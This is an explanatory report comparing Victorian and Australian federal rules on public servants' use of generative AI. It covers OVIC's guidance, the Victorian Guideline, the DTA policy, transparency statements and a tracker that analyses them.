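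The new text is also more explicit about work that comes before a decision. OVIC wants the same care at earlier steps if the tool's contribution "significantly influences or materially assists" the organisation in deciding. Its examples include research, summarising facts or evidence, and making a prediction or recommendation. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough. In the complaint example, the tool's summary determined what the department knew when it made its offer, even though the tool did not make the decision.

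OVIC now links the risks to particular principles. An organisation may breach IPP 2 if it uses someone's information for a purpose the principle does not permit, and IPP 3 if the information is wrong. Collecting information for a fully automated decision that significantly affects a person may be unfair under IPP 1. In 2025 OVIC mentioned only a general risk of unfair decisions.

In March 2025 OVIC wrote that generative AI tools "must not" be used for decisions or assessments with consequences for individuals, without limiting this to public tools. The June 2026 version keeps the prohibition only for public tools and softens the wording slightly, to "should not".

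OVIC has not explained the change. One possible reason is that the 2025 enterprise text was inconsistent. Its passage on privacy policies assumed that organisations might use AI output to help decide eligibility for a service or payment, which is hard to do without the tool contributing to an assessment. Maddocks' *OVIC's updated resources for use of GenAI tools* (2025), a law firm's commentary for public bodies, nevertheless stressed that OVIC advised against using public or enterprise tools in decision-making. An organisation that based its policy on that advice now has a stricter rule than OVIC's.

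However, the Guideline has not changed. It still states that staff should not use generative AI to make decisions or undertake assessments, and it makes no exception for enterprise tools. OVIC's text would allow a department to use Copilot to assess whether applicants qualify for a grant, with an officer confirming each result, if the department took care and complied with the IPPs. The Guideline states that the department should not do this, and if it went ahead, its head would have to give written reasons to the Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet.

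If the officer only asked Copilot to summarise each application, the Guideline would probably allow it, but OVIC's caution would apply because the summary would materially assist the decision. An organisation can comply with both by following whichever is stricter at each stage. This is consistent with the Guideline, which sets minimum requirements and should be read together with regulators' guidance. But OVIC's June 2026 enterprise document doesn't mention the Guideline, so a manager who reads only that document could easily conclude that AI assessments are now acceptable. For special bodies, which the government only encourages to adopt the Guideline, that conclusion may be correct.

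### AI agents

Like the Guideline, OVIC's two documents have no specific rule for AI agents. OVIC defines generative AI as a type of AI that creates content, and did not add agents when it revised the documents in June 2026. The closest provision, already in the 2025 version, makes organisations responsible for "all actions and content" that their enterprise tools generate. The caution about automated decision-making would also apply to an agent that decided something important about a person.

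This settles who is responsible but not what an agent may do. OVIC's advice on access controls, for example, is mainly about what a tool can show a user. An agent with the user's permissions might also be able to delete a file or send it to someone.

In another of OVIC's examples, an assessment officer asks an enterprise tool to write a letter rejecting Person A's application, based on an earlier letter to Person B. The officer skims the six-page result, signs it and emails it to Person A, who finds Person B's name and personal information inside. OVIC calls this a breach of IPP 2 and probably of IPP 3. The officer had a chance to catch the mistake. If an agent drafted and sent such letters by itself, nobody would have that chance unless the organisation required a person to check them first. Neither OVIC nor the Guideline specifies which of an agent's actions need a person's approval.

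### OVIC's rules for its own staff and meetings

OVIC's policy for its own staff, adopted on 27 July 2025, is stricter than its public guidance. Its ban on using AI to inform decisions also covers earlier steps in the process. OVIC had therefore identified the problem of earlier steps almost a year before it changed its public guidance, which only cautions other organisations about them. An OVIC officer who used AI to summarise a complaint, as in the $20,000 example, would probably be breaking the staff policy.

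The policy also bars staff from using AI for content that requires critical thinking or forming a position, such as policy, analysis or recommendations. Staff may not rely solely on a tool to summarise complex documents, or try to remove identifying details from personal information so they can use it in a prompt. They must tell colleagues and stakeholders how they used AI, and should not use a tool if checking its output would take more effort than the tool saves.

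OVIC has also set conditions for outsiders who bring AI note-takers to meetings with its staff. They apply to public bodies, contractors, members of parliament and the public, whether the meeting is online or in person:

- In sensitive meetings, OVIC prefers that nobody use generative AI. These are meetings about information with a marking of OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above and a rating of at least 2 on the state's scale of potential harm.
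- In other meetings, OVIC staff decide case by case whether to consent to an enterprise tool.
- Nobody may use a public tool in any meeting with OVIC staff.
- Anyone who intends to use a tool must say so at the start, and explain what kind it is, what it is for and what will happen to the content.

OVIC wants to avoid inaccurate records, monitoring of its staff and the indiscriminate collection of sensitive information. It has limited means to enforce the conditions, particularly against a member of the public with a transcription app on their phone. If someone uses AI in a sensitive meeting anyway, OVIC staff may speak only in general terms and deal with the details separately, and may ask to check any AI-generated minutes.

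### The AI Mission Statement and tools already in use

While OVIC was setting limits, the government was encouraging public bodies to use more AI. In January 2026, Jacinta Allan's Labor government published an AI Mission Statement, *Victoria: AI-Driven, Business-Ready*. Most of it concerns investment, data centres and jobs, but one of its six "pillars" is public-sector adoption (Victorian Government, 2026). The government promised to identify where AI would bring the greatest benefits, train public servants and plan the necessary infrastructure. It also promised assurance mechanisms, clear security settings and ethical standards. It set no dates or measurable targets for these public-sector actions.

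Its main example was VicGov Chat, a chatbot that the Department of Government Services developed with Cenitex, a state-owned technology provider, as a safer alternative to public tools. Staff can use it to summarise documents, prepare drafts and ask about internal policies. In a pilot with 1,000 users from April to July 2025, around 80 per cent said it saved them time, but the Mission Statement gives no results on accuracy. The department launched the tool in early 2026, according to its *2026–27 Budget Estimates questionnaire* (2026).

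The Mission Statement also describes a pilot at the Coroners Court, where a tool searches large volumes of case material for key information to help coroners, solicitors and investigators. Five months later, OVIC urged care with the earlier steps in decision-making, which this use closely resembles.

Some uses of AI may fall outside the generative AI rules. The State Revenue Office, which collects state taxes, uses AI in its contact centre to direct callers according to what they say. The office's *Award‑winning customer service* (2026) reports that the project was a finalist for an industry award in March 2026, and iTnews' *State Revenue Office Vic expands AI use in its contact centre* later covered its expansion. The office does not say whether the system is generative. If it only recognises speech and chooses a queue, neither the Guideline nor OVIC's two documents would apply, although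 the IPPs would still protect any personal information it recorded.

### The change of government

On 1 December 2026 the new Liberal and Nationals government announced that it would abolish the Department of Government Services "in its current form". Premier of Victoria's *A fresh start for the Victorian Public Service* (2026) assigns the department's shared services to the Department of Treasury and Finance and its customer-facing work to the Department of Premier and Cabinet. Other functions will go to more suitable departments. The government said it would stage the changes to avoid disrupting services during a high-risk weather season, but gave no completion date.

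The Department of Government Services leads policy on digital technology, data, cyber security and records across government, according to its *About the department*. It also maintains the state's practical AI guidance, and it was responsible for the unreleased assurance framework, staff training modules and the planned AI Advisory Committee.

The announcement does not say who will take over this AI work. The practical guidance could go to Premier and Cabinet, which issued the Guideline it supports, or to Treasury and Finance if the government treats it as part of shared services. The Guideline's future ownership is less uncertain because it belongs to the Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet, a position the government is giving to Dean Yates. The announcement also doesn't mention the interdepartmental AI committee, which approves material changes to the practical guidance,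 according to the Victorian Government's guidance page.

The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which received OVIC's 2024 compliance notice, will become the Department of Human Services and Communities under the same secretary.

Two days later the government named Bridget Vallence as its choice for Minister for Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, a role she will hold along with responsibility for skills and training. *A new Liberal and Nationals team ready to deliver a government* (Premier of Victoria, 2026) lists the AI portfolio among the economic ones, with trade, small business and manufacturing. Evan Mulholland, the incoming Minister for Customer Service, has the task of making everyday dealings with government easier. The government did not say which of them, if either, would oversee public servants' use of AI, or whether it would keep the previous government's Mission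 Statement.

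## Federal public-service policy and how Victoria's rules differ

Federal AI policy does not bind Victorian public servants. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) writes it for the Australian Public Service, the federal workforce. The DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. Defence and intelligence agencies are exempt, and separate federal corporations such as the ABC, the national broadcaster, are only encouraged to follow it. Victoria's Guideline covers more of its own government, because it also applies to most public entities.

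Federal and Victorian bodies also follow different privacy laws, the Privacy Act 1988 for federal agencies and the PDP Act for Victorian bodies. But the two systems share a set of ethical principles and a framework for applying them.

### The national framework

Australia's AI Ethics Principles date from 2019. Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, developed them with the federal industry department. The eight principles cover the wellbeing of people, society and the environment; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; safe and reliable operation; transparency, including the ability to explain results; accountability; and contestability. Contestability means that people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system or its results when it significantly affects them.

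On 21 June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments jointly published the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, which sets out practices for each principle. Assurance here means checking, and being able to show, that a use of AI is lawful, safe and working as expected.

A government that plans to use AI should write down the system's purpose and consider whether a non-AI option would do the job. It should try the system in a small pilot, test it, keep monitoring it and be ready to switch it off if a problem can't be fixed. If nobody can fully explain how the system reaches its results, the government should record why it went ahead and supervise the system more closely. Five broader "cornerstones" cover governance, data, risk, technical standards and procurement. Low-risk uses should involve little paperwork.

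The framework uses "should" for nearly all of these actions and the firmer "will" mainly for obeying existing laws. It sets no deadlines or penalties and leaves each government to write policies that suit its own laws. New South Wales had made its own assurance framework mandatory in 2022. Victoria had no equivalent, but the national framework cites OVIC's first statements on Copilot and ChatGPT and features Public Record Office Victoria's recordkeeping policy as an example of transparency.

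Under the framework, governments should disclose their use of AI to the people it may affect and keep a register of when they use it, why and with what limitations, but the Guideline requires neither. Until Victoria releases its own assurance framework, its public bodies are relying on one that was meant to be a basis for state frameworks rather than a substitute for them.

### The federal policy and its deadlines

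The DTA gave federal staff their first directions on generative AI in July 2023, three months before OVIC's statement on Copilot. Brandon How reported in *'Unacceptable risk'* that the interim guidance warned against using these tools for service delivery and decision-making but allowed them where the risk of harm was low. According to Information Age, the guidance also advised staff to be sceptical of the output and double-check any facts.

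A binding federal policy followed on 1 September 2024, almost three months before Victoria's Guideline. iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* described its two requirements. Each agency had to make someone accountable for carrying out the policy and publish a statement of its approach to AI by the end of February 2025.

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and added many more duties. Most are in the DTA's *Strategy and oversight* and its *Preparedness and operations*:

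- Within six months, agencies had to settle a strategic position on adopting AI and explain it to staff.
- Within 12 months, they must train all staff in responsible use, set up a process for AI incidents and give staff and the public ways to report safety concerns.
- Also within 12 months, they must create an internal register of AI uses, with an accountable owner for each.

Agencies must also complete an impact assessment before they deploy any AI use that the policy covers. The DTA (2026) gave agencies until 15 June 2026 to have a strategic position and until December 2026 to meet the other new requirements. In early December, it was therefore too soon to judge compliance with any of the new requirements except the strategic position.

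The register and the assessments cover only some uses of chatbots. Under the DTA's criteria, the policy applies to a use if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, or is designed to use personal information. The policy generally doesn't cover grammar checkers, AI features in search engines, or early experimentation that puts nobody at risk.

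For a general-purpose product such as Copilot, a federal agency may assess each use separately or assess the whole product as one use, rated at the level of its riskiest application. The second option prevents an agency from giving Copilot a low rating on the grounds that most people use it for simple tasks such as editing emails. OVIC is more demanding, since it considers a single privacy assessment for a whole organisation unlikely to be enough.

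If an agency decides to deploy an AI use that it has rated as inherently high-risk, its accountable official must notify the DTA. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, this notification is for coordination and does not stop the agency from going ahead.

The federal policy therefore treats AI that influences a decision as something to assess and record. This is close to OVIC's 2026 position, which urges care with such uses, but looser than the Guideline, which rules out using AI for assessments.

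### Unreleased information in public tools

In October 2025 the DTA replaced its interim guidance with two documents on public tools, one for staff and one for agencies. *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter information marked OFFICIAL if their agency's policy allows it. They may not enter personal information, anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, or material whose copyright belongs to someone else.

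OFFICIAL is the ordinary marking for routine government business, published or not. The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* expressly lets agencies use information "created for business operations and services" with generative AI. The advisory covers generative AI in general, so on its own it might refer only to enterprise tools, but the DTA relies on it for public tools.

The Department of Finance applies the permission in the same way. Its transparency statement allows information up to OFFICIAL in public tools, and up to PROTECTED, a much higher marking, in the Microsoft 365 Copilot that runs inside its own network. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes internal staff guidance from March and April 2026 that also bases the choice of tool on the classification of the information, not the task.

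So federal staff may enter some unreleased information that Victorian staff may not. For instance, staff could enter the memo about office parking into ChatGPT at a federal agency that permits this, but not at a Victorian one.

The DTA also tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public, which narrows the permission. An employee who followed this advice would enter only material that could do no harm if released, and would leave out an unannounced restructure even if the document was marked only OFFICIAL. OVIC allowed roughly the same material in February 2024, before Victoria tightened its rule. Victoria's current test is cruder than the federal approach, which depends on each employee's judgement about harm, but it is easier to apply and check.

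The federal guidance is stricter than Victoria's on copyright. A federal employee could not upload the think-tank report from Victoria's official example to a public tool if the think tank held the copyright, unless perhaps the report's licence allowed it.

The DTA's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends that agencies allow access by default where appropriate, with safeguards such as upload blockers and warning screens. It argues mainly that restrictive policies drive staff to use these tools where their organisation cannot see them. This is plausible, but the DTA gives no figures to support it. In Victoria's child-protection case, the department had no specific rule when the worker used ChatGPT, so the case shows that demand existed but does not show that a ban created it.

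*Not sensitive?*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, describes the guidance as a shift from caution to controlled access. When the DTA (2025) announced the change, it confirmed that agencies still make the final choice.

Home Affairs has also taken over part of the work of approving tools. Agencies may give staff access to products hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or certified hosting companies, which include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Any other provider must first pass an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence. Agencies must still put each tool through their own technology approval process, but they do not have to investigate who controls the major suppliers. Victorian bodies have no such shared list.

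### The AI Plan for the Australian Public Service

On 12 November 2025 the Minister for Finance, Katy Gallagher, launched a plan to substantially increase the use of AI across the federal government. Under the Australian Government's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), every public servant will have training, guidance and access to generative AI tools. The Department of Finance (2025) also promised to be clear about when government uses AI.

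Every federal agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer by July 2026, at the level of senior executive or above. iTnews contacted 30 departments and agencies and reported in *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) that most of the work would probably go to people who already held senior jobs. Some might also be the accountable official under the DTA's policy. This would save money, but the two roles have competing aims because a Chief AI Officer promotes adoption, while an accountable official must ensure the agency follows the rules. Victoria requires neither role.

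The plan's main tools are GovAI, a central platform where agencies can build and host AI services, and GovAI Chat, an assistant for all federal staff. AAP's *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* described GovAI Chat as the government's answer to ChatGPT. The plan scheduled a trial version of GovAI Chat for mid-2026 and GovAI's foundational services for late 2026. Victoria launched VicGov Chat in early 2026, before either was due.

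The same list includes two measures that would fill gaps in Victoria's system. One is a central register of completed assessments of AI tools, so that agencies could reuse each other's work. The other is an AI Review Committee that would give agencies written advice. It would start with one or two high-risk projects in late 2026 and eventually review all high-risk projects.

### The two systems compared

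The federal duties marked with an asterisk fall due in December 2026.

| | Federal agencies | Victorian public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Information allowed in public tools | Up to OFFICIAL, including some unreleased information, if the agency agrees | Only what is already public or cleared for release |
| Personal information | None in public tools; uses designed to handle it need an impact assessment* | None in public tools; allowed in enterprise tools where the use complies with the IPPs |
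| Approved tools | Each agency approves its own, from providers that Home Affairs accepts or that pass a foreign-ownership assessment | Each body approves its own after privacy, cyber security and legal assessments |
| Named accountable officials | Required, with an owner for each use that the policy covers* | No specific AI role required |
| Published transparency statement | Required, with a review at least once a year | Not required |
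| Register of AI uses | Internal register, shared with the DTA every six months* | No register to publish or share; bodies document their tools for recordkeeping |
| Training | Mandatory for all staff* | Bodies must make sure staff know the risks and their responsibilities; OVIC expects training |
| Non-compliance | The accountability standard sets no penalty; privacy law applies separately | Written reasons to the Secretary for departing from the Guideline; OVIC can serve a compliance notice for serious privacy breaches |

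Federal policy places more organisational and disclosure requirements on agencies, while Victoria's rules are tighter on what staff may enter into AI tools and what AI may do. The last row needs careful reading because Victoria's strongest sanction comes from privacy law, not its AI rules.

### What transparency statements tell the public

The largest difference is that federal agencies must publish a statement about their use of AI, while Victorian bodies need not. Under the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, an agency must explain why and in what ways it uses AI, how it monitors its systems and how it protects people from harm. It must also disclose whether the public deals directly with AI or may be significantly affected by it, and give contact details for questions and concerns.

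The statement does not have to list individual uses and can instead sort them into the broad categories of the DTA's *Appendix D*, which has seven patterns of use and six areas of government work. One pattern, "decision-making and administrative action", includes both a system that refuses a benefit and one that puts cases in order for an officer to read. A person whose claim fails may learn from the statement that the agency uses AI in decisions, but not whether it used AI in theirs. Agencies give the more detailed register to the DTA and can choose whether to publish it.

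Compliance was patchy in the first year. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), an evaluation written for a research centre on automated decision-making, concluded that statements were harder to find than they should be. It also identified 30 bodies potentially covered by the policy that appeared to have no statement. The DTA considers some of those bodies exempt, according to Region (2026), which also reported that some published statements were informative and others gave little detail. The DTA keeps a central list of links but does not validate what agencies publish (*Australian Government AI transparency statements*).

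By June 2026, ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker that Ben Swift started at the launch of the AI Plan, had found statements from 112 of 126 agencies. It classed another 11 as exempt and three as not having published yet. These figures are compatible with the evaluation's count of 30, which was made earlier and may have used a different list of agencies.

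The tracker copies every statement daily and records any changes. It also measures how much wording agencies share. It removes links, punctuation, formatting and capital letters from each passage, then searches for the same words in other agencies' statements and, separately, for phrases from the DTA's template. An agency's originality score is the share of its text, by length, that matches neither. In June 2026 the federal health department had the lowest score, at 0 per cent.

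ANU Cybernetics' *Reading the data* counts 175 groups of shared passages but does not treat them as proof of who copied whom. The statements had existed for about nine months before tracking began, and two agencies may both have used a draft that was never online. The matching also compares only exact wording, so an agency can raise its score by rewording a sentence. For a separate measure that compares meaning, an AI model turns each statement into a string of numbers, and the tracker calculates how close any two are.

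A statement with a low originality score can still be informative. If an agency does have a person check all AI output, the template's sentence about this is as useful as a new one. Some matches are also trivial. For example, the tracker's page for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts the title "Artificial intelligence transparency statement" as a passage shared with 11 other agencies.

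That department's August 2026 rewrite is much longer than the previous version but still unclear about AI's role in decisions. It describes AI outputs as starting points for research and "not for decision-making", but its section on decision-making lists using AI to draft recommendations for a person to consider. Both may be accurate if officers treat the drafts sceptically, but an outsider can't tell how much a draft influenced an officer's decision.

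Changes between versions can be more revealing than the wording of any one of them. The tracker now uses an AI model to summarise these changes, so the summaries are a guide to the statements and not a replacement for them. Three departments' rewrites in early 2026 each disclosed something new and dropped an earlier promise:

- The Department of Social Services named the tools its staff use, including the transcription service Otter AI, and promised that a person would check all output. The tracker's summary also notes that it dropped a general commitment to protect the public from negative effects.
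- The Department of Veterans' Affairs disclosed that it uses AI to analyse the text of veterans' claim responses, with staff still responsible for the decisions. It removed commitments to monitor AI use and to review the statement each year, according to the tracker. The annual review remains compulsory under the DTA's standard whether or not the department promises it.
- The Department of Education ruled out automated decision-making. The tracker records that it also removed its examples of AI use and a commitment that the public would not deal with a chatbot. This does not show that it has introduced one, only that it no longer promises not to.

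An ordinary reader would not see these omissions, because an agency's website shows only the current text and the DTA's central list has no version history, as ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* points out. The disclosure duty has still given the public some information of a kind that Victorian departments don't have to publish about themselves, such as which transcription service federal social services staff use.
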